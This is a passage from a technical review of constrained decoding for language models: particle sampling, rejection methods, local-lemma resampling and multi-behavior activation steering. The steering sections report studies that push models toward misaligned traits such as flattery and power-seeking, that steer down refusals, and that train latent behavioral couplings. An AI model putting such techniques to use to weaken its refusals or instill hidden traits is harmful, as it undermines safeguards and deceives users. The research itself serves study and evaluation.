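| Mask, slower checks at the end | 28.9% | 0.39 | – | 58.1% |
| The same, with correction for masking | 25.7% | 0.40 | 34.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with copying during generation | 41.9% | 0.58 | 40.7% | 62.0% |

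*Results from Loula and colleagues. Molecules have a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1, and the other columns show accuracy. The data science task had no grammar mask.*

The slower checks and the copying produced most of the gains. Correcting for masking clearly helped only on database queries, where copying made no measurable difference. Copying also reduced the number of particles needed. On every task except goal inference, SMC with a tenth as many particles did at least as well as importance sampling.

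The amount of text generated between comparisons also matters. In the data science task, Loula and colleagues compared particles after each complete line of code, because a program that ends mid-line can rarely run.

### Early hints for rules that resolve late

Some rules can't be fully checked until the text is complete, but a partial draft can still hint at the result. McCurdy and colleagues built an English tutor that had to use particular grammatical constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". A draft may satisfy this rule in its last sentence, so no prefix is invalid. Their prefix checker therefore lowers a particle's weight, without eliminating the particle, until the word "enjoy" appears. When the text is complete, a parser checks for the full construction, and its result replaces the prefix checker's.

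With Llama 3.1 8B and up to six constructions at once, more particles raised the share of requested constructions that appeared.

| Particles | 1 rule | 2 rules | 3 rules | 4 rules | 6 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 44.8% | 38.2% |
| 4 | 79.8% | 74.0% | 60.7% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| 8 | 82.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 86.6% | 86.3% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 68.2% |

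These percentages count individual constructions, so the share of answers that satisfied every rule was lower. If the six constructions appeared independently, each at a rate of 68.2%, only about 10% of answers would contain all of them. With six rules, going from 8 to 32 particles added only 1.5 points. A FUDGE-style classifier guiding the same model averaged 69.1% over all the lists, between the averages for 4 particles (67.5%) and 8 particles (71.6%).

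A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrote the checkers from short descriptions of each construction, but McCurdy and colleagues had to rewrite 8 of the 29 by hand. When they extended the method to 1,222 constructions, the model wrote usable checkers for all but four. This makes it practical to write early hints for a long list of rules if someone reviews them.

Adding a rule can also increase the number of particles needed. With four particles, the small model Qwen 2 0.5B used a single target construction in 95% of its answers. Also limiting it to a beginner's vocabulary cut this to 85%, and doubling the particles to eight brought it back to 94%.

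It is harder to determine how much of this comes from the hints. McCurdy and colleagues switched off the prefix checks, which turns the method into rejection sampling. With eight drafts, Qwen 2 0.5B then succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 98% with the hints. The gap was larger with a single draft (36% against 58%), when there is nothing to copy or drop, so much of the gap probably comes from scoring, because the rejection sampler scored zero whenever its parser found no valid draft.

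On the lists of one to six rules, Llama 3.2 1B produced a fully valid answer in 19.1% of cases with one draft and 55.7% with 32 drafts. Extra drafts alone helped less than their number would suggest, probably because some cases were much harder than others, as in Vasileva's best-of-5 test.

Particles that run in parallel still take time and memory. With 32 particles, Llama 3.1 8B generated about 60 words per minute, slower than the 70 to 90 words per minute at which second-language learners read. In a sample run, peak memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics card rose from about 16 gigabytes with one particle to 26 with eight and 39 with sixteen.

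### Estimating the surviving mass from a few tokens

The weight correction for masking depends on the surviving mass, the total probability of all permitted tokens. Computing it exactly means checking the whole vocabulary, which is too slow for rules without a compiled grammar. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling estimates it, usually by checking only two or three tokens per step.

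The decoder draws a token from the model and checks it. If the token is invalid, the decoder removes it and draws again from the rest, until it finds a valid token to add to the text. This token has the same distribution as under masking. The decoder then continues the search until it draws a second valid token, which may be the same as the first. It uses the second search only to estimate the surviving mass:

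estimate = (1 − r) / (n + 1).

Here r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number of rejections in both searches together.

In the earlier example, the next token had to be a digit, and the model gave digits a total probability of 0.4. Suppose the other 0.6 is all on a single word.

| Draws | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, digit | 0.16 | 1 |
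| Digit, word, digit | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Word, digit, digit | 0.60 | 0.2 |

The estimates average 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.4, although no single estimate equals 0.4. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased in general. SMC can use such estimates because the average of a product of independent unbiased estimates is the product of the true values. The noise makes the weights more uneven but does not change the target.

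An invalid token slows the search only if its probability is comparable to or larger than the total probability of all valid tokens. Few tokens are usually that likely, so the method uses most of its computation where the model is about to break a rule. It also runs faster with models that already tend to follow the rules.

On a pattern-matching task, searching for one valid token was about 50 times faster than masking (0.13 seconds per output versus 6.91), with no loss of accuracy. This was the only task on which full masking was practical for Lipkin and colleagues to run. The comparison uses the version without weights, which skips the second search.

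On a set of JSON formats, the weighted version with five particles produced the most valid documents.

| Method | Valid documents | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 68.3% | 2.4 |
| Token checks, one output | 78.1% | 3.8 |
| Ten complete drafts, keeping valid ones | 84.5% | 6.2 |
| Ten particles, checks only in the weights | 86.6% | 6.3 |
| Five particles, adaptive weighted rejection | 90.3% | 10.5 |

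Token checks alone left more than a fifth of the documents invalid because the checker could detect some violations only in a complete document. Much of the further gain came from making several attempts, since generating ten ordinary drafts and keeping the valid ones already reached 84.5%. On molecules, where the checker could identify exactly which prefixes had a valid continuation, five weighted particles scored the same as one unweighted output (0.568).

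### How many particles are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the total variation distance between SMC's output and π. For N particles and H units of text,

distance ≤ H × √(C × (1 + D) / N).

C is the largest factor by which π raises the probability of any next unit. When the units are tokens, C is the token-level coverage. D measures the error in the estimated values. It is the largest chi-squared divergence, over all prefix lengths, between the distribution of prefixes that π would produce and the distribution that the estimated values favor.

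At each length, 1 + D is the average of V̂/V* multiplied by the average of V*/V̂, with both averages taken over prefixes of answers drawn from π. If every estimate is double the true value, the averages are 2 and ½ and D is zero, because a shared factor cancels out of the weights. If half the estimates are double the true value and half are exact, the averages are 1.5 and 0.75 and D is 0.125. The bound therefore depends on average errors, whereas earlier theory mostly required every estimate to be close.

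The local version of the running example has H = 20, C = 1.25 and D = 0, so the bound is √(500/N). Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would take 50,000 particles, or 50 million tokens. Eight particles already sample exactly in that version, so the bound can be extremely loose. It is mainly useful for showing that longer text, rules the model rarely follows and uneven value estimates increase the error.

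SMC gives a stronger guarantee than VGB, the backtracking random walk, when the value estimates are accurate only on average. It also runs its model calls in H parallel rounds, while VGB needs on the order of H² sequential steps.

Golowich and colleagues also show how to make the error fall much faster as particles are added. If each run is weighted by its own estimate of Z, SMC outputs follow π exactly across many runs, with any number of particles. The usual procedure is biased because it weights every run equally. Their variant returns a run's output with probability proportional to its estimate of Z and otherwise starts again. In the example with two openings, runs dominated by chatty texts have lower pass rates and therefore lower estimates of Z, so the variant would usually discard them. The proof requires every value estimate to be within a constant factor of the true value, and the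 number of particles to grow roughly in proportion to H.

SMC still needs many particles even when the values are exact. Suppose the model writes random bits, and the target makes 1 twice as likely as 0 at every position. A decoder guided by the exact values writes 1 with probability 2/3 and needs only one particle. SMC with eight particles writes 1 only 64.7% of the time, because when many particles draw a 1 in the same round, they raise the total weight, which reduces each one's share. Over 1,000 bits, this small bias produces a total variation distance of about 0.48, compared with about 0.12 for 32 particles. In general, the number of particles must grow at least in proportion to √H to keep the distance small.

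A variant called SMC-RS removes this problem by replacing the weights with rejection. The system picks a random particle, extends it by one unit, and accepts the result with probability proportional to V̂(new)/V̂(old). It repeats this until it has N accepted particles. Each acceptance depends only on that particle's own values, so the particles no longer interfere with one another. With perfect values, even a single particle is an exact sample from π. In the local version of the running example, eight particles would take about 10,000 tokens with SMC-RS, versus 8,000 with ordinary SMC.

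With imperfect values, a method that chooses which particles to keep without using later scores cannot guarantee accuracy for arbitrarily long outputs with a fixed number of particles. Golowich and colleagues construct cases in which every estimate is within a factor of about 20 of the truth, yet no such method can guarantee a distance below 1/3 with log H / (4 log log H) particles or fewer, where H is the output length. For 1,000 units this formula gives less than one particle, so the result places no practical limit on outputs of that length. It does suggest that scores from later steps might help.

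### When a less faithful sampler gets better answers

Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a target they could also sample directly. They gave one language model, Qwen3-0.6B, two prompts. Answers to the first prompt formed the base distribution, answers to the second formed the target, and the ratio of the two probabilities gave the exact value of every prefix. With 32 particles, SMC's sampling error was higher when the two prompts led to less similar text and when the team distorted the values more, as the theory predicts.

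Mathematics problems gave a different result. On most problems in a standard set, SMC with 32 particles, guided by a model that scores partial solutions, found the correct answer at least as often as best-of-32. On ten of these problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the scores distinguished good partial solutions from bad ones. Settings with a larger chi-squared error, which should make the output less faithful, often led to more correct answers.

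They suspect that sharper scores eliminate more of the wrong partial solutions, along with some correct ones. That helps when any correct solution will do, but it would harm a chatbot that should keep the model's range of styles or viewpoints, because the eliminated texts might all share one style or viewpoint.

### Loss of variety from copying

Copying also makes the particles more alike. In the local version of the running example, if eight particles go through a copying step after every paragraph, two of the finished answers share an opening paragraph about 97% of the time. Copying only when the effective sample size is low slows this down. Returning one answer per run avoids the problem, but an application that needs 100 separate answers must then run SMC 100 times. That takes 800,000 tokens, compared with 125,000 for redrawing paragraphs.

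Copying can make particles within a run more similar without making the results less varied. In Loula and colleagues' molecule task, it improved both drug-likeness and diversity. Copying is riskiest when an early score is wrong, because it can then remove every particle that would have done well later.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites some of the copies. After each copying step, the system finds low-scoring duplicates and proposes a new last block of text for each. It generates two short continuations of both the old and new versions to estimate how promising each version is, then accepts or rejects the change with a Metropolis–Hastings rule, as in the revision method described earlier.

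On 82 programming problems, ordinary SMC solved 73% with 16 particles and did no better with up to 128. The version with rewriting and lookahead reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem. On the full set of problems, with 16 particles, the same model scored 78.7% without these additions and 87.8% with them. This comparison tests both additions together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

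This system is not a faithful sampler either, because it deliberately favors text to which the base model already assigns high probability, and its copying and rewriting steps target different distributions. It also ran unit tests during generation, so its scores mainly measure how well it searches for a program that passes tests. Finding such a program is the right goal for code, but the scores provide little evidence about whether particles can preserve a model's distribution under many behavioral rules.

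### Training the model instead of adding particles

Particle methods repeat their extra work for every request. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (September 2026) asked in *GrammarRL* whether training could replace that work when the output must always follow the same grammar. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own grammatical outputs, without human-written answers. The reward was higher when the original model assigned the output a high probability, and when it could easily reconstruct the input from the output. After training, the model writes one answer with a token mask, choosing the most probable permitted token at each step.

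Tuccio and colleagues compared a trained 1-billion-parameter model with particle methods that ran ten outputs on the original model.

| Method | Sign-language glosses | Document topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, ten outputs | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| SMC, ten particles | 0.236 | – | 0.578 |
| Trained model, one output | 0.554 | 0.400 | 0.577 |

*Quality scores from 0 to 1, on a different measure for each task. Glosses are written labels for signs.*

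The trained model did far better than SMC on glosses and matched it on named entities while generating a tenth as much. A different balance of the two rewards raised its named-entity score to 0.621, although Tuccio and colleagues chose that balance using the test data. Importance sampling remained ahead on document topics. SMC did worse on glosses than a single masked output from the untrained model (0.339), so the trained model's large lead there is partly due to scores that guided SMC's particles badly.

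These tests measure whether one answer is right. Like GUARD, this method changes the model's distribution and needs retraining whenever the rules change. It always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same answer to the same input and cannot sample from π. Tuccio and colleagues suggest using the trained model as the proposal for a particle method. The weights could then correct the skew that training introduced, and a better proposal should need fewer particles.

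## Resampling only the parts that fail

Particle methods discard a partial output when one part goes wrong. If most of a finished draft is fine, keeping the good parts and redrawing only the ones that break a rule may take less work. Computer scientists have studied this idea closely for logic formulas and graphs, where each constraint depends on only a few of many independent random choices.

A product catalog is a close equivalent in text. Suppose a model writes 1,000 product descriptions independently, in separate calls, and each has a 10% chance of containing a joke. Under the rule, two neighboring descriptions may not both contain jokes. The descriptions are the variables, and each of the 999 neighboring pairs is a constraint. Only about one catalog in 9,900 satisfies every constraint, so redrawing whole catalogs until one passes would mean generating 9.9 million descriptions on average.

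### The Lovász local lemma

The violation probability p is the largest probability that fresh random values break any single constraint. The degree Δ is the largest number of other constraints that share a variable with any one constraint. In the catalog, p is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and Δ is 2 because the pair 5–6, for example, shares a description only with the pairs 4–5 and 6–7.

The Lovász local lemma, which Paul Erdős and László Lovász published in 1975, guarantees that some assignment of values satisfies every constraint whenever

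e × p × (Δ + 1) ≤ 1,

where e is about 2.718. The number of constraints does not appear in this condition. With p = 0.01, it permits Δ up to 35, however long the catalog is.

For m constraints, the lemma guarantees only that the acceptance rate Z is at least (1 − 1/(Δ + 1))ᵐ. This bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, so valid assignments may be rare, and finding one requires a more efficient method than redrawing everything.

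### Moser-Tardos resampling

The method in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma* (Moser and Tardos, 2009) starts by drawing every variable at random. It then picks any broken constraint, redraws only the variables in that constraint, and repeats this step until no constraint is broken. A redraw may break other constraints that share those variables, and the method then has to fix those too.

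Under the lemma's condition, this takes an average of at most m/Δ redraws, according to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020). For the catalog, Moser and Tardos's more general bound gives a much lower limit of about 10.3 redrawn pairs, or about 21 descriptions on top of the original 1,000.

The proof traces each redraw back to the earlier redraws that could have caused it. These causes form a tree, in which each redraw has at most Δ + 1 kinds of direct cause. A particular tree of t redraws has a probability of at most pᵗ, because each redraw required a separate set of random values that broke a constraint. The number of possible trees grows by a factor of at most about e(Δ + 1) with each added redraw. When ep(Δ + 1) is below 1, the probability of each tree shrinks faster than the number of trees grows, so long chains of redraws are unlikely.

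### How local repair skews the output

Moser-Tardos resampling does not generally sample from the target distribution π. For example, suppose a catalog has three descriptions, each equally likely to contain a joke (1) or not (0). Five of the eight equally likely patterns are valid, so π gives each of those five a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the software always repairs the first pair before the second.

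| Pattern | Moser-Tardos | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 010 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 001 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 20% |
| 101 | 16.7% | 20% |

Once the first pair is valid, six patterns are equally likely: the five valid ones and 011. To repair 011, the software redraws descriptions 2 and 3 and keeps the 0 in first place. But that 0 is no longer random, because the software would have redrawn the first pair if the first description had also contained a joke. Keeping the 0 splits the probability of 011 among 000, 010 and 001, and gives none to 100 or 101.

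Haeupler, Saha and Srinivasan (2010), in *New Constructive Aspects of the Lovász Local Lemma*, show that the skew is limited, in the sense that known upper bounds on the probability of an event under π also hold for the algorithm's output. However, Guo, Jerrum and Liu (2016), in *Uniform Sampling Through the Lovász Local Lemma*, point out that such results don't guarantee a small total variation distance.

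Moser-Tardos resampling is exact in the special case that *Fundamentals of Partial Rejection Sampling* (Jerrum, 2021) calls extremal, where two constraints that share a variable can never be broken at the same time. An example is assigning random directions to one-way streets so that no junction has all its streets pointing inward. Two neighboring junctions cannot both break this rule, because the street between them points toward only one of them. For extremal problems, the average number of redraws equals the probability that exactly one constraint is broken, divided by the probability that none is.

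If the model writes the paragraphs independently, the local version of the running example is extremal because its constraints don't overlap. The formula gives 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ / 0.8²⁰ = 5 redraws. With the 20 original paragraphs, the total is 25 paragraph draws, the same as before.

### Partial rejection sampling

Guo and colleagues make local repair exact for any set of constraints on independent variables by redrawing more than the broken constraints. In each round, the software chooses what to redraw as follows:

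1. Start with a set containing every broken constraint.
2. Examine each constraint that shares variables with the set. If the current values of those shared variables would allow it to be broken, add it to the set. If they already rule that out, leave it out.
3. Repeat step 2 until no neighboring constraint remains undecided, then redraw every variable in the set.

In the three-description catalog, the pattern 011 breaks the second pair. The first pair shares description 2 with the second, and because that description contains a joke, the first pair could be broken too and joins the set to be redrawn. The software therefore redraws all three descriptions, which removes the skew but is no better than rejection sampling.

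With four descriptions, the method can keep one of them. Suppose the first two contain jokes and the third does not. The software adds the pair 2–3 to the set because description 2 contains a joke. It leaves out the pair 3–4 because description 3 has no joke, so that pair is valid whatever description 4 contains. The software then redraws the first three descriptions and keeps the fourth. The choice of what to redraw did not depend on the fourth description, so it is still equally likely to contain a joke or not, and keeping it does not skew the results.

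For four descriptions, this takes 7.5 draws on average, compared with 8 for redrawing everything. The saving is much larger for the original catalog. Guo and colleagues' analysis implies that each round leaves, on average, at most 42.5% as many broken pairs as the round before, so all the rounds together redraw at most about 70 descriptions on average.

| Method for the 1,000-description catalog | Average descriptions written | Follows π |
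|---|---|---|
| Redrawing complete catalogs | 9.9 million | Yes |
| Moser-Tardos resampling | at most about 1,021 | No |
| Partial rejection sampling | at most about 1,070 | Yes |

Partial rejection sampling is exact whenever it finishes, but it can be slow. Guo and colleagues prove that the average number of redrawn constraints grows only in proportion to m if 6epΔ² ≤ 1 and 3erΔ ≤ 1. Here r is the largest probability that the variables shared by two constraints take values that would allow one of them to be broken. A small r keeps the set of constraints being redrawn from spreading across the whole problem. Without the second condition, the method can take exponential time.

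These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The catalog meets the first, at 0.65, but not the second, because r is 0.1 and 3erΔ is 1.63. Resampling is still fast, according to Guo and colleagues' separate analysis of this type of rule.

### The threshold for efficient sampling

Sampling from π is harder than finding one valid assignment. The lemma's condition limits p times Δ, but Guo and colleagues cite a proof that even approximate sampling becomes NP-hard in general once p times Δ² exceeds some constant. For years, the known algorithms for general constraints required much smaller violation probabilities. *Sampling Lovász Local Lemma for General Constraint Satisfaction Solutions in Near-Linear Time* (He, Wang and Yin, 2022) requires p to shrink roughly as 1/Δ⁵, improving on an earlier 1/Δ⁷.

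In September 2026, Achlioptas (2026), in *A sampling Lovász Local Lemma*, reached the right power of Δ with an approximate sampler that works whenever

4 × e × p × (Δ + 1)² ≤ 1.

Its running time is polynomial only if the number of variables per constraint, the number of values per variable and Δ all stay fixed. *A Counting and Sampling Lovász Local Lemma* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then gave an exact sampler under the same condition. The average number of constraint checks it needs is proportional to m.

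Both methods add the constraints one at a time. In the three-description example, a sample that satisfies the first pair's rule has one of six patterns, each with probability 1/6. Adding the second rule removes 011, and a uniform sampler must share its 1/6 equally among the five remaining patterns. Moser-Tardos resampling gives it to only three of them. The new samplers use a weighted series of local changes to spread it evenly. Achlioptas notes that stopping at the first valid assignment can introduce bias, so that sampler's random walk may pass through several valid assignments before it stops.

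With p = 0.01, the new condition permits Δ up to 2, compared with 35 for the lemma. In the catalog, a ban on jokes in both of two neighboring descriptions has a Δ of 2, so it just qualifies. If the ban extends to any two descriptions within nine places of each other, Δ rises to 34. Moser-Tardos resampling is then still guaranteed to find a valid catalog quickly, but the theorem no longer guarantees efficient sampling.

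Such cases may still be tractable. Liu and colleagues describe their condition as optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. The hardness proof they cite applies when pΔ² is around 30 (4e²), whereas their sampler requires it to be below about 0.09. At p = 0.01, the proof doesn't cover values of Δ below about 54.

A single p and Δ can also be misleading when constraints differ. *A General Counting and Sampling Lovász Local Lemma* (Jain, Mizgerd and Pham, 2026) gives an approximate sampler that allows a separate violation probability for each constraint, so a rule that overlaps with many others is acceptable if it is rarely broken. The sampler runs in polynomial time even if Δ grows with the problem. However, the proof uses a constant of 1/100, which Jain and colleagues did not try to improve. With that constant, p would have to be below about 0.0008 for the catalog.

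### What carries over to text

None of these papers applies the theory to language models, so its use for text is an inference. The main obstacle is that the theorems require independent variables. Separately written catalog entries are independent, and the 20 medicine descriptions in the running example would be too if each came from its own call to the model. Partial rejection sampling would then be exact even if some rules linked neighboring paragraphs, such as a ban on starting both with the same word. But paragraphs written separately cannot refer to one another, so the base distribution is no longer that of an ordinary answer.

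In an ordinary answer, each paragraph depends on all the earlier ones. The random numbers the software uses to pick tokens are still independent, so they could serve as the variables, but every paragraph's rule would then depend on the numbers for paragraph 1. All 20 rules would overlap, so Δ would be 19. The lemma would require each rule to fail at most 1.8% of the time, and the sampling threshold would require at most 0.023%, but in the running example each fails 20% of the time.

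The software could instead redraw paragraph 7 and keep the later paragraphs word for word. This changes the probability of the kept text, because the model would have written it after a different paragraph 7. The correct probability of a new paragraph, given everything around it, is proportional to

p(new paragraph | earlier text) × p(later text | earlier text, new paragraph).

Drawing the paragraph from the model accounts only for the first factor. The software can correct for the second by running the model once over the later text, without generating anything. If 650 tokens follow and each becomes 0.1% less probable on average, the later text becomes about half as probable. With a 1% drop per token, it becomes about 690 times less probable, and a sampler that accepted new paragraphs in proportion to this change would reject nearly all of them.

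Even with this correction, a single repair isn't exact, because the model wrote the later text to follow the faulty paragraph. If paragraph 7 suggests a dose and paragraph 8 discusses it, redrawing only paragraph 7 favors replacements that fit a discussion of doses, although such discussions may be rare in answers that were valid from the start. A long series of corrected changes, like the Markov chain revisions described earlier, can remove this bias if it can reach every valid answer. He et al. warn that small local changes often cannot reach every solution. For example, if every paragraph must be in the same language as its neighbors, no series of valid single-paragraph changes can turn an English answer into a French one.

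Harvey and Vondrák (2015), in *An Algorithmic Proof of the Lovász Local Lemma via Resampling Oracles*, offer a possible way to handle variables that aren't independent. They replace the simple redraw with a resampling oracle, a procedure designed for the particular problem. Such oracles exist wherever the original lemma applies, but they aren't always efficient, and Harvey and Vondrák aim to find a valid outcome rather than to sample from π. Liu and colleagues list extending their own method to resampling oracles as an open question.

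Ahmed and colleagues developed the closest related method for language models and used it to enforce Sudoku rules and avoid toxic words. It takes an unconstrained draft from the model and builds a simpler distribution around it that is easier to constrain. It then draws valid answers from that distribution and reweights them to correct approximately for the dependence between tokens. The method is not Moser-Tardos resampling and doesn't rely on the local lemma.

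### Rules that involve the whole answer

A rule about the total word count depends on every paragraph. Adding such a rule to the 20 single-paragraph rules raises Δ from 0 to 20, even if the model writes the paragraphs independently. When the word count is wrong, Moser-Tardos resampling redraws the whole answer, including the paragraphs that had already passed.

If all k constraints concern the whole answer, as in the global version of the running example, each overlaps with the other k − 1. The lemma then applies only if p is at most 1/(ek). In that case, the share of drafts that break at least one constraint is at most kp, which is no more than 1/e, or about 37%. Redrawing complete drafts until one passes would take fewer than 1.6 attempts on average, so the lemma guarantees nothing useful for such constraints.

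Local repair can still help with a mixed list. If the paragraphs are independent, the system can redraw failed paragraphs until all 20 local rules hold, then check the word count and start over if it is wrong. Both stages are exact, so the output follows π. If half of the answers that pass the local rules have an acceptable length, the system needs an average of 50 paragraph draws, or 2,500 tokens, while redrawing complete drafts takes about 173,000. Shortening only the longest paragraph would take even fewer tokens, but it would skew the output toward answers with paragraphs of similar length.

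## Activation steering with several behaviors at once

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it generates text, to try to make it break fewer rules. If this works, a system that regenerates whole answers or single paragraphs when they break a rule has to do so less often. Steering needs no retraining and no checker during generation, but it does need access to the model's internals, so customers of a hosted model can use it only if the provider offers it.

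### From contrasting examples to a vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for that token, its activation, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. A steering vector is a direction in the space of these activations. To find one for a behavior such as brevity, researchers run the model on examples that show the behavior and on examples that don't, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

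v = (average activation with the behavior) − (average activation without it).

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used five prompts that call for a behavior and five that call for its opposite or for neutral text. They paired each prompt with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples per behavior. During generation, the software replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

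h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength. A negative α suppresses the behavior. The later layers work from the shifted activation, so the probabilities of the next token change.

The steering strength and the layer both need tuning. As Bas and Novak raised the strength from 1 to 20, the target behavior peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found that steering the answer's language worked best at an early layer and steering its length worked best at a middle one. Steering the language at the last layer they tried had almost no effect.

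Steering adds very little computation. Adding k vectors to an activation of d numbers takes on the order of k × d operations per token (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026, *ORBIT*). For 20 vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 82,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model. If the strengths are fixed and all the vectors act on the same layer, the software can sum them in advance, so the computation per token no longer depends on the number of vectors.

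However, steering guarantees nothing. Like fine-tuning, it leaves every token with a nonzero probability, so the system still has to check the finished answer.

### Why vectors interfere

The simplest way to steer several behaviors is to add all the vectors at once:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ.

Suppose two steering vectors, v₁ and v₂, each have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is c. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Adding α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ to the activation then moves it by α₁ + cα₂ along v₁ and by α₂ + cα₁ along v₂.

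In Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone. Adding both at strength 1 moves the activation only 0.55 along each direction, so each loses almost half its effect. The vectors for casual and empathetic tones had a cosine of 0.46, and adding both moves the activation 1.46 along each. A strength that worked for one vector alone is therefore wrong when another is added. To restore the full shift for the concise and expert tones, each vector needs a strength of about 1.8, which pushes the activation further from its usual range and risks incoherent text.

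Small overlaps between vectors add up when many are combined. If 20 vectors all have a cosine of −0.05 with one another, the other 19 cancel 95% of each vector's shift. If the cosines are all +0.05, each shift nearly doubles. Vectors can also differ in length. At one layer, the longest trait vector that Ghasemi and colleagues extracted was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate the sum unless the software rescaled it.

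Averaging the vectors instead of summing them limits the total disturbance, but with 20 vectors at right angles, each behavior gets only a twentieth of its usual push. Another option is to remove the overlap between two vectors by projection, replacing v₂ with v₂ − cv₁. The new vector no longer moves the activation along v₁, but v₁ still moves it along the original v₂, so the adjustment protects the first behavior and not the second.

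| Combination, with strengths of 1 | Shift along "concise" | Shift along "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sum after removing the overlap from "expert" | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The ORBIT method rotates the activation instead of adding a large summed vector to it. It finds the space that all the target directions span and turns the part of the activation inside that space toward whichever behaviors the current token lacks. The length of that part and everything outside the space stay the same, apart from an optional small push afterward. Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on three models and two sets of behaviors, and measured the share of targeted behaviors that a judge model scored higher with steering than without. On average, summed vectors raised the scores of 96% of the targeted behaviors when there was one target, 47% when there were two and 38% when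 there were three. ORBIT raised 98%, 66% and 56%. These figures are rough, because the paper's text and its table disagree on some of them (57% and 81% in one case).

A system can also add each vector at a different layer. This only partly separates the vectors, because a shift at an early layer carries through to later ones. Kang and colleagues tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors for the answer's language, for conciseness and for a lower tendency to refuse. Steering for language and fewer refusals together worked better than asking for both in the prompt, but steering for language and conciseness generally worked worse than prompting. Steering for all three worked better than prompting, though prompting was a weak baseline there because the prompted models often refused anyway.

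Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles, as most of theirs were. The vectors for other behaviors may not be so close to right angles. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) contrasts their result with a study that found that the steering directions for the Big Five personality traits depend on one another.

### Fifty behaviors, one at a time

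Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at layer 15, with 1,000 test prompts for each. A judge model scored how clearly each behavior appeared, from 0 to 100. They never combined two behaviors.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
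| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting for general dispositions and much worse for roles that require specific knowledge. For formatting, it could produce double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters, so it is a poor substitute for a token mask on mechanical rules.

The steered answers were also less relevant (44.0 on average, compared with about 80 for prompting) and less coherent (49.3, compared with about 88). These averages may overstate the loss at a sensible setting, because they cover all trials, including some at strengths that made the text incoherent. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict which vectors would work (correlation −0.05), so an operator has to test each vector separately.

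### Choosing a layer at every token

Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, argue that no fixed choice of layers suits a whole answer. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, the layer whose activations aligned best with a given trait changed as the text went on. Their method, SYNC, therefore chooses again before each token:

1. While the model reads the prompt, add the average of all the trait vectors at every layer.
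2. Before each new token, measure how well each layer's activations over the last 32 tokens align with each trait vector, compared with the running average for that layer and trait.
3. Subtract the average score of the other traits at the same layer. What remains is the trait's margin.
4. Starting with the largest margin, assign each trait the free layer where its margin is highest, and add its vector only there.

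Wicaksana and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with one set of four traits and one of three. All seven traits were undesirable, including power-seeking and flattery, and the researchers steered both toward and away from them. They measured how many points a trait's score rose on a judge's five-point scale for each unit of steering strength. The table gives averages for the set of four traits.

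| Model and source of vectors | One averaged vector | Fixed separate layers | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, contrasting examples | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mistral, contrasting examples | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Llama, trained vectors | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Mistral, trained vectors | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

SYNC came first in 21 of the 28 combinations of trait, model and vector source, and significantly beat both alternatives in 15. It trailed on flattery in all four settings. The effects were modest, since a slope of 0.23 amounts to a difference of about two thirds of a point between the strongest push away from a trait and the strongest push toward it.

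Most of the gain seems to come from steering the prompt rather than from choosing layers during generation. When Wicaksana and colleagues added prompt steering but kept the layers fixed, the improvement was significant in three of four settings. Choosing the layers again at every token then improved the slope significantly in only one setting. The scores measured only the traits, so they don't show whether the text became less coherent.

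### When one vector brings out another behavior

Orthogonal steering vectors can still interfere if the model has learned to associate the behaviors. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters who each had two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from keeping their friends. After this training alone, the model rarely or never showed either habit in its own answers.

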